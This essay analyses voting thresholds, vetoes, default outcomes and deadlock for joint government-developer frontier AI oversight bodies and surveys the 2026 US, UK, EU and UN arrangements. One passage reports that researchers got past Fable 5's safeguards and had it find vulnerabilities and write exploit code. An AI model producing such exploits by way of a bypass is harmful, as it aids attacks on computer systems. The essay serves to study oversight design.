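# Decision rules for joint oversight bodies for frontier AI: vetoes, consultation and deadlock

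## What a joint oversight body decides, and how its decision rule works

A joint oversight body is a standing body in which AI developers and governments both have a formal role in overseeing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Independent experts often sit on it too. It differs from an ordinary regulator, which excludes the companies it regulates from its deliberations, and from a trade association, which excludes governments. Developers are included because they have the models and many of the people who understand them, and governments because they have the power to enforce a decision.

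Proposals made in 2026 include such bodies. In July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body for frontier AI models, with industry and government representatives on its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution for the same models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

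The members of a joint oversight body can use the powers in its charter only through a decision rule, which sets who votes, how many must agree, and what happens if too few do. Two bodies with the same members, powers and evidence can reach opposite results because their decision rules differ. For example, one may withdraw a model that the other allows.

### Four kinds of decision

Most decisions a joint oversight body might make would set a test standard, clear or stop a model's release, order an emergency halt, or change the body's own rules or membership.

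A test standard sets which dangers evaluators look for, how they look, and what result counts as too dangerous. In Hassabis's plan, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, the body would choose and regularly update the benchmarks that make a model "frontier-class". A vote on benchmarks would therefore also decide which companies the body oversees. If the members cannot agree on an update, the old standard presumably stays in force while models advance.

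When people talk about oversight, most have in mind the decision to clear or stop a model's release. The body makes this decision for one model at a time, based on its test results.

An emergency halt differs mainly in how little time the members have to decide. They may have hours, with the model already in use or a training run under way. Hassabis's proposal includes a similar power. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that the body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown in development. Coordinating a slowdown among willing companies is much milder than ordering one company to switch off a model.

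The last kind of decision changes the body's own rules or membership. The threshold for these decisions protects all the other thresholds. If five of nine members can rewrite the charter, they can remove a clause that requires seven votes to stop a release. Founders of international organisations seem to have understood this. A rough survey by the research group Forethought, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), finds that the strictest thresholds usually cover money, security and amendments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, requires 85% of votes to amend its articles.

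A body can also test models without deciding anything, and its decision rule matters only once a finding has consequences. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized Hassabis's plan on these grounds, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. He said the standards body would evaluate whether models are dangerous, "with no plan for what to do once they are."

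### The parts of a decision rule

Suppose an oversight body has nine members: three governments, three developers and three independent experts. They are deciding whether to stop the release of a new model.

All nine might vote, or the developers might have only a consultative role, with a right to be heard before a decision but no vote on it. The usual reason for denying developers a vote is fear of capture, in which companies steer the body that oversees them. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, raises this concern about the Hassabis plan in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, arguing that the plan would give AI companies excessive influence over how the body is run, financed and organised.

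Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, based for instance on how much they pay in or how much they use the body's services. The IMF weights votes by a formula based largely on the size of each member's economy. Under chamber voting, separate groups of members must each approve a decision. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, works this way. According to Forethought, its rule in effect requires two-thirds of the whole Council plus a majority or a tie in each of four chambers. If the nine-member body treated governments, developers and experts as three chambers and required a majority in each, any two developers could stop any decision, even if the other seven members supported it.

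The threshold is the number of votes a proposal needs. In a nine-member body, it can be a simple majority of five, a supermajority such as six or seven, or unanimity. A veto lets one member block a decision that all the others want. Unanimity gives every member a veto, but a charter can also give vetoes to only some members. The UN Security Council, for example, needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members.

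Under consensus, a body adopts a decision without a vote if no member formally objects. Each member therefore has a veto in practice, as under unanimity, but a member with mild doubts can stay silent and let the matter pass. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules in their charters, including many that habitually decide by consensus. These rules probably still matter when nobody invokes them, because a member who knows that the others could outvote it has less bargaining power than one whose objection would be final.

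The default outcome is what happens if the body decides nothing. For example, the developer may be allowed to release the model, or barred from releasing it. Deadlock occurs when no option can get the votes it needs, so the default outcome stands. At least one member usually likes that outcome.

A charter can give one member, some members or an outsider a fallback power to act when the body is deadlocked. One variety is the snapback, which restores suspended measures unless the body votes to keep them suspended. Suppose the nine members suspend a ban on some class of models for a year. The ban returns at the end of the year unless enough members vote to extend the suspension, so those who want the ban back need only withhold their votes.

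### The same veto under opposite defaults

Whether a veto makes a body cautious depends on the default outcome. Suppose the nine members decide by unanimity and split eight to one.

| | Eight want the model released, one wants it kept off the market | Eight want the model kept off the market, one wants it released |
|---|---|---|
| Release needs approval | The model stays off. The lone objector prevails. | The model stays off. The eight prevail. |
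| Release is free unless the body stops it | The model goes out. The eight prevail. | The model goes out. The lone objector prevails. |

Along each row, the members' preferences hardly seem to matter, because the default holds unless all nine agree to depart from it. One objector is therefore enough to keep a model off the market where release needs approval, or on the market where release is allowed unless the body stops it.

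The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this deliberately. As Forethought describes it, WTO members automatically adopt a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless there is a consensus against it, an arrangement known as reverse consensus. Every member has a veto under both rules, but ordinary consensus would let the losing country block the ruling, while reverse consensus lets the winning country block its rejection on its own.

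A high threshold therefore favours one outcome, and that preference needs a justification. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that requiring a three-fifths vote in a legislature for new spending favours not spending, which is acceptable if there is a good reason, for example that special interests push too much spending through. For a model release, the reason would have to come from comparing two mistakes, releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one. People who think the first mistake is far worse have reason to require approval before release, while those who expect most models to be harmless and delay to be damaging have reason to allow release by default.

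Defaults can also change while the membership stays the same. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would at first share models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release, and TechCentral quotes Hassabis as saying that passing the assessment could later become a requirement for deployment in the US market. That would move the body from the bottom row of the table to the top. If the charter gave a developer a veto, the developer could at first use it to protect its own release. Once passing the assessment became a requirement, the developer could no longer use the veto to get its own model released, but it could keep a competitor's model off the market.

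### Nine members, one vote

The earlier vote on stopping a release, with release as the default, can show how much difference the threshold makes. This example assumes that each of the nine members favours stopping the release with probability 0.9, that they decide independently, and that nobody abstains, bargains or trades votes.

If a body has nine members who vote independently, and each is 90% likely to vote to stop a model, the body will stop it only about 39% of the time under a unanimity rule (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

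If approval requires at least six of nine votes, the chance of approval is the sum of the chances of exactly six, seven, eight and nine yes votes. The chance of exactly *j* yes votes is the number of ways of picking *j* members out of nine, times 0.9ʲ, times 0.1⁹⁻ʲ. The total is 0.045 + 0.172 + 0.387 + 0.387, or about 99%, compared with about 39% if all nine must vote yes.

In this example, the proposal fails under unanimity 61% of the time, and there is a 39% chance that it fails because of a single no vote. That vote might come from a member whose basic interests are at stake or from one who found the test results a little weak, and under unanimity either one blocks the proposal. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) studies majority voting with an added veto, which can separate the two cases. A member with doubts can vote no without blocking the proposal,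 while a member with a vital interest can still veto it. The paper argues that this rule combines the good properties of majority rule and unanimity when members hold private information. The rule relies on members using the veto only when their vital interests are at stake.

If a body has *n* members and a proposal needs *k* votes to pass, the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop the proposal, has *n* − *k* + 1 members. When that many members withhold their support, at most *k* − 1 votes remain, which is one too few. In a body of nine, the blocking minority is one member under unanimity, four if a proposal needs six votes, and five if it needs five.

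If the members are not all alike, the three developers might always vote against stopping a release, because their own could be next, while each of the other six members still favours stopping it with probability 0.9.

| Votes needed to stop the release | Blocking minority | Chance of stopping it, all nine alike | Chance of stopping it, developers always against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 39% | 0% |
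| 8 | 2 | 77% | 0% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 99% | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | over 99% | 89% |

At a threshold of seven of nine or higher, the three developers are a blocking minority, so the body can never stop anything if all three oppose stopping it. At six of nine they are one vote short of blocking, but without their votes all six other members have to agree, so a nominal two-thirds majority requires unanimity outside the bloc. The probability of that is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At five of nine, one of the six can dissent, and the probability rises to 89%.

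The independence assumption is somewhat doubtful, since members of an oversight body would read the same test reports and talk to each other, and their votes would tend to move together. At the extreme, if all nine members always vote the same way, the proposal passes 90% of the time under every threshold in the table. The 39% figure is therefore probably too low for a body whose members broadly want the same thing. But if three members vote against a proposal as a bloc, it fails under a threshold of seven even when the other six all support it.

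*The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) defines a rule under which a proposal passes if it gets at least *k* yes votes, and otherwise the status quo stands. As *k* rises, the chance of passage stays close to 100% over a range of low thresholds, drops steeply, and then stays close to zero. Requiring one more vote in a charter may therefore barely change the chance of passage or nearly eliminate it, depending on where the members' views place the steep drop. In a nine-member body, raising the threshold from five votes to six barely changes the chance of acting when the members are like-minded, but lowers it by 36 percentage points when the developers are opposed.

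Unequal votes can give one member a veto. Changes to the IMF's articles need 85% of the votes, so any member or group with more than 15% can block them. The United States has about 17%, and Forethought notes that it is the only country with such a veto. Most decisions of the Council of the European Union need the support of a set share of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. The population threshold would let the three largest countries block a decision by themselves, so the treaty requires at least four members to block one.

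The formula can also be used to measure the effect of the default outcome. If the developers still favour release and the others are still 90% likely to oppose it, but six votes are now needed to clear the model rather than to stop it, four opponents are enough to keep it off the market. The chance that at least four of the six non-developers oppose it is 98%. With the same members, opinions and two-thirds threshold, the chance of stopping the release was 53% when that took six votes.

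With a threshold of five votes out of nine, the figure is 89% under either default. When the number of members is odd and nobody abstains, a simple majority rule favours neither outcome, so the default does not affect the result.

If a nine-member body needs six votes to clear a model, any four members can stop it. Dougherty and colleagues argue that a threshold below half leads to reversals only if it applies to both making and undoing a decision. They illustrate the standard objection to such thresholds with a town of 100 voters and a threshold of 40, where 43 voters pass a tax for street repairs and 45 others then repeal it. On the US Supreme Court, four of the nine justices can agree to hear a case, and the other five cannot undo that decision. A charter could similarly let four of nine members order an emergency halt but require at least six votes to lift it, so that the other five could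 not lift it by themselves.

### Decision costs and exploitation costs

In the worked example, each extra vote required makes it harder to act, which seems like a loss if the action is a good one. Members might still want a strict rule because they choose it before they know which actions the others will propose.

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), the American law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes survey the main voting systems in use and find all of them controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests. A higher voting threshold raises decision costs (the difficulty of agreeing), because more members must say yes, but lowers exploitation costs (the harm of being outvoted),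 because the majority can override fewer members.

Suppose that stopping a release is worth 1 to each of eight members, while the ninth, the model's developer, would lose 5. The group would have a net gain of 3. Under unanimity, the developer will refuse unless the others pay it at least 5 for its consent. They could afford to, since they gain 8 between them, but arranging the payments is itself expensive, and the developer may hold out for 7. Even a member who would gain from a decision can refuse in the hope of getting something in return. Decision costs include both the expense of arranging payments and the trouble caused by members holding out.

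Suppose instead that stopping the release benefits each of five members by 1 and leaves each of the other four worse off by 2. The proposal passes under a five-of-nine rule, even though the group as a whole loses 3. Such losses are exploitation costs. A unanimity rule would have prevented them, because no proposal can pass under it if any member believes it would be worse off.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out this idea before Posner and Sykes, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), with "external costs" in place of exploitation costs. As Dougherty and colleagues retell their argument, a single person with authority over a town's budget might tax everyone equally and repair only the roads he drives on. Requiring everyone's approval prevents this, but agreeing on any repairs then takes a great deal of time. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock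 thought unanimity would be best if reaching agreement cost nothing.

Dougherty and colleagues modeled this formally and found that unanimity had less of an advantage over lower thresholds. In one simulation, 100 voters belong to three groups of 35, 30 and 35, whose members on average lose 0.3, break even, or gain 0.3 from a proposal. A typical voter's expected loss is slightly above 0.1 for thresholds under 45 votes, falls sharply between 45 and 55, and is roughly zero beyond that. A threshold of about 60 therefore gives voters nearly all the protection of unanimity, and reaching a decision takes much less time and effort.

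High thresholds can even hurt the people they protect. In another of their cases, one group systematically misjudges proposals, and strict rules then block changes that would have benefited everyone, including that group. A developer could easily be in this position if it sincerely overrated the safety of its own model.

It would be rash to apply the figure of 60 to an AI body. The paper acknowledges that the voters in its model do not strategise or adapt to the rule, and it mentions a small dissident group as an exception to some of its results. Three developers who always oppose a stop order are such a group. In the nine-member example, they are fully protected from a stop order only if the rule requires at least seven votes.

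Both kinds of cost are costs to members. If deadlock allows the release of a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on people who have no vote. A rule that minimises the members' combined costs may therefore be a poor rule for everyone else. This matters more for safety oversight than for sharing mining revenue, and it is a reason to treat the trade-off more as a guide to what rule members will accept than to what rule they should have.

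Posner and Sykes propose quadratic voting as a remedy. Members buy votes, and the total price rises with the square of the number bought, so a member who cares a lot about a decision can show it by paying more. They concede that the system may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

### Why members with unlike interests want stricter rules

The more often a member expects to lose votes, the more it risks being exploited by the majority. According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes predict that groups of similar members will accept looser voting rules, while groups with differing interests will insist on stricter ones.

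The nine-member body shows why. If every member, including the developers, favours any given stop order with probability 0.9, then under a six-vote rule a particular developer will oppose a stop order that passes about one time in ten. It can accept that, because each of the other eight members will lose about as often over the years. If the developers instead always oppose stop orders, each of them loses 53% of the time under a six-vote rule and 89% of the time under a five-vote rule, and the losses never even out. Requiring seven votes reduces their losses to zero. Developers in that position would probably ask for seven, and governments would probably notice that this lets the developers block any stop order by voting together.

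The severity of a loss matters as well as its frequency. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experimental study of voting thresholds, starts from the principle that the threshold for a proposal should be higher the more strongly its opponents expect to feel about it, and lower the more strongly its supporters do. Participants who chose thresholds adjusted them in the right direction, but not far enough. They leaned towards balanced rules, which left minorities under-protected and substantially reduced the groups' welfare. A stop order could deprive a developer of its main product for a year, which is a reason for a higher threshold, but a dangerous model could do even greater harm, which is a reason for a lower one. Applying the principle therefore requires estimates of both harms.

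The historical record fits the general prediction reasonably well. Forethought reports that states first gave up unanimity in the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. These unions had narrow powers, and their expert staff were more willing than diplomats to accept majority decisions. Among organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, those dealing with security were more likely than others to require unanimity. These patterns show which rules founders chose, but they don't measure how well those rules worked.

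Countries may refuse to join an organisation that gives them no means of fully protecting their interests, which the World Economic Forum (2015) calls a participation constraint. A veto is one such means, and the right to leave is another. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans find signs that states treat the right to leave as insurance. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common in those that used majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity.

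How much a veto is worth to a developer depends on what happens if the developer leaves the body. If review is voluntary, a company that keeps losing votes can leave and go on selling its models. If release requires the body's approval, leaving means giving up the market, so a company that could have accepted a simple majority rule under voluntary review has much more reason to insist on a veto.

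## Who can decide or block under the AI arrangements of 2026

Based on public information, developers and governments do not vote together under any of the main arrangements that now cover frontier AI, though one arrangement is secret and its rules could differ. In each case someone decides, and often someone else can block, sometimes without a formal role in the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who decides | Who can block | What happens without agreement |
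|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | The US president and six companies | Each company, for its own models | Nobody outside the company | The company does as it thinks best |
| Voluntary framework for early access | US agencies and developers that opt in | The developer, on release | Formally nobody; in practice the US government, by asking | Release, if the order means what it says |
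| Export-control letter of 12 June | The Commerce Department and Anthropic | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary | No foreign national may use the model |
| British testing before release | The AI Security Institute and developers | Each developer, on what to share | The developer and, until October, the US government | Britain does not test the model before release |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | The European Commission and developers | The Commission, on enforcement | The Commission, after release | The model stays on the market |

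### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed this two-page accord on 29 September. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watching for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. An independent board committee will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

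Each of the four commitments operates within a single company. An auditor who finds that the controls have failed reports this to the board committee and has no further role. The committee might hold back a dangerous model, but each company designates its own committee, so a good deal depends on how independent those directors are. The accord gives neither the president nor other companies a say over a company's release.

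The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. These meetings are the closest the accord comes to a joint body, but published accounts mention no voting rule or government seat. Without a voting rule, a new standard would presumably apply only to the companies that adopt it, and no company could stop the others from adopting it.

The signatories wrote that it may "over time" make sense to turn the four commitments into law, but they named no date or event that would prompt this. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Londono (2026), in a post for the libertarian Cato Institute titled *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other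 governance questions unanswered.

A voluntary accord also cannot remove the government's existing statutory powers, and self-policing had apparently not ruled out new demands from Washington. Within two weeks, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, as Courtney Rozen of Reuters noted in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

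### The voluntary framework for early access

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most capable models early. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model next. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does.

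The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The director does not have to consult developers, though agencies may share assessments with them.

Developers still decide whether to release their models. Trump specified in the order that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that he could not lawfully have gone further without authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

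As written, the arrangements are therefore weakest on participation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

If a developer takes part and officials are still worried when the 30 days run out, the order gives them no power to hold the model back, so release is presumably the default. But the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody has publicly defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension or what happens when they end. She wants release to be the explicit default, with officials required to invoke a specific legal power and explain why if they want to restrict a model for longer.

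On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts this episode and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Opinion on this does not divide neatly by party, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also says the order set up an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

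OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit its launch. Outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had, so the evidence for a licensing system consists of one request that OpenAI followed and one order that Anthropic had to obey. But the order to Anthropic was only two weeks old when OpenAI limited its launch, and a company in that position would have had to be very confident in its legal advice to refuse.

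The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access then and found no published criteria for choosing them. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A developer deciding whether to join may therefore not know which decisions it could later appeal, or to whom.

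### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

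Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company took its concerns to senior government officials.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described the controls as the US government's most significant step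 so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5, the model the general public had been using, remained switched off.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

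It is hard to say what persuaded officials to lift the controls, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the specific changes or assurances were not immediately clear. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls mentioned Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. In its own published list of commitments, Anthropic said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

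The danger may have been small. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, and the government never publicly named a specific threat. Still, officials on 12 June did not have the results of the next two weeks of testing, and waiting for them would have been the worse mistake if the report had been as serious as they feared.

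### The rule, notice and appeal that applied in June

The decision required only Lutnick's signature. He used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells a company, usually in private, that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

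The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both required the department to go beyond its earlier practice. It had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the technology or the code, was not an export.

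A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also reported doubts about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system.

The letter blocked one release and also reversed the default outcome. Under the executive order, a developer could release its model if the government did not respond, whereas the letter barred Anthropic from serving any foreign user without approval from the department that wrote the letter. Lutnick made this change ten days after the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The two documents do not formally contradict each other, because the order left intact any powers the agencies already had by law.

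The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Politico quoted an unnamed senior White House official as saying that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Hours of urgent talks are perhaps reasonable in an emergency, but the government had published no criteria that would let a company know in advance what would count as one.

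There was no clear, public route of appeal either. The only reported court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion. The case therefore ended without settling whether the department had the power it used, and the department could try to use that power again.

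The Atlantic Council article proposes a slower procedure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, would review models, and the export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. In effect, either office could veto any restriction. To suspend public access to a model already in use, the government would also need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would have to send that finding to committees of Congress within 48 hours. An emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

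This would probably have shortened or prevented the June shutdown, but it would also have let either office delay a justified one. The same article acknowledges that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director. De Mooy's remedy leaves the power to act where it is, but afterwards the developer would receive a written explanation of the decision and could appeal to a different government authority.

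### The block on British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 by the government, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but it can test them before release only if the developers give it access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* recounts a September Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from outsiders until US authorities had judged them secure. Rozen, citing the Telegraph, describes this as a request that the companies not share new models with the institute before release. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

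The White House got a veto over what a company shows to British testers, even though it had no formal vote. This was presumably because it has far more power over an American developer than Britain does, and the June shutdown had just shown the extent of that power.

There is a case for giving a government some power to block foreign tests of a model. If it thinks the model could help attackers, it may want to examine the model before any foreign state does, even a friendly one. But blocking a test doesn't block the release, and if the model is released anyway, the only effect is that fewer people have looked for its flaws.

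The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. Narayan had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles had helped. The problem was solved by personal diplomacy, and no published rule prevents it from recurring. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Conner, writing that same week, still could not tell whether the secret US framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

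### The Paris Call and the EU's code of practice

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signatory can presumably judge for itself when testing is appropriate, so the group has little to vote on.

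The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers can use it to comply with the AI Act of 2024, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. A developer does not need approval before putting a model on the EU market. Afterwards, the European Commission can demand information, ask the developer to restrict or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. Companies that signed the code meet in a taskforce chaired by the Commission's AI Office, where they can discuss how to apply the code but have no vote on enforcement.

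The difference from June is mostly procedural. The Commission, like Lutnick, can act against a developer's wishes, but before fining the developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The developer can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### Three proposals that leave the rule open

Twenty-two political leaders issued the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, asking UN members to explore a new institution. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

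The leaders demanded that companies test models before release and give independent experts enough access to judge the risks. They also demanded that governments coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members consider a body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

A power to convene states does not include a power to make decisions, and the leaders did not settle who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold, how many states would have to agree on a response, or whether the developer could continue in the meantime. If states had to agree unanimously and the default were release, any one of them could keep a model on the market. The leaders also did not describe a seat for companies, whereas Hassabis's standards body would have industry on its board.

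The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times, which notes that more leaders can still sign it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. He went further on 23 November, Al Jazeera reports, by asking countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

In May, OpenAI expressed support for a global body led by the United States with China as a member, the two countries missing from the call. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The article contains no voting rule.

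"Led by" could mean that the United States chairs the meetings, which would give it influence over the agenda but no extra votes. It could also mean that the United States has more votes than any other member, as it does in the IMF, or a veto that China lacks. China would have little reason to accept a US-only veto unless membership brought it something else of value. If both had vetoes, the body could act only when the two agreed, and they often might not agree on high-risk deployments. Sharing information about risks would be easier, because a country can share what it knows without anyone else's vote.

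OpenAI's proposal also needs the US government to lead, but Trump has rejected calls from technology executives for a coordinated global approach to regulating the industry.

Britain did not sign the September call. At the UN General Assembly that month, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI. LBC reports that he will make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact and listed its topics as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. It remains a proposal for 2027.

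Burnham has not said how the signatories would take decisions under the compact, or who would carry out the independent checks. The G20 would agree the compact itself by consensus, so the United States or China could block the text or demand changes in return for its support. Trump has already said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". If he does, Burnham may have to choose between a weaker compact and one without the United States, where the leading developers are based.

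## The case for giving members a veto

Writers on AI oversight use "veto" for several different powers. A government can hold a veto in a body it belongs to, as the United States does at the UN Security Council. A developer could hold one too, perhaps even over decisions about its own models. Some writers also use the word for an overseer's power to stop a developer, which is closer to what a licensing office does. A member's veto makes it harder for the body to act, whereas the power to stop a developer gives the body a way to act. The two can conflict, because a developer with a veto could block a vote to stop it.

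### Why members might insist on a veto

One argument for vetoes is that they can help persuade powerful states to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against building AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It argues that no such agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. The draft treaty puts both countries on an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so neither can outvote the other.

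A government that joined an oversight body without a veto would be letting other countries decide something it thinks its survival may depend on. They might vote to close its laboratories while a rival trained models in secret. It can avoid this risk by staying out, but a body without the leading AI countries would oversee very little frontier AI. Supporters of vetoes conclude that letting these governments block decisions is better than having an agreement they never sign.

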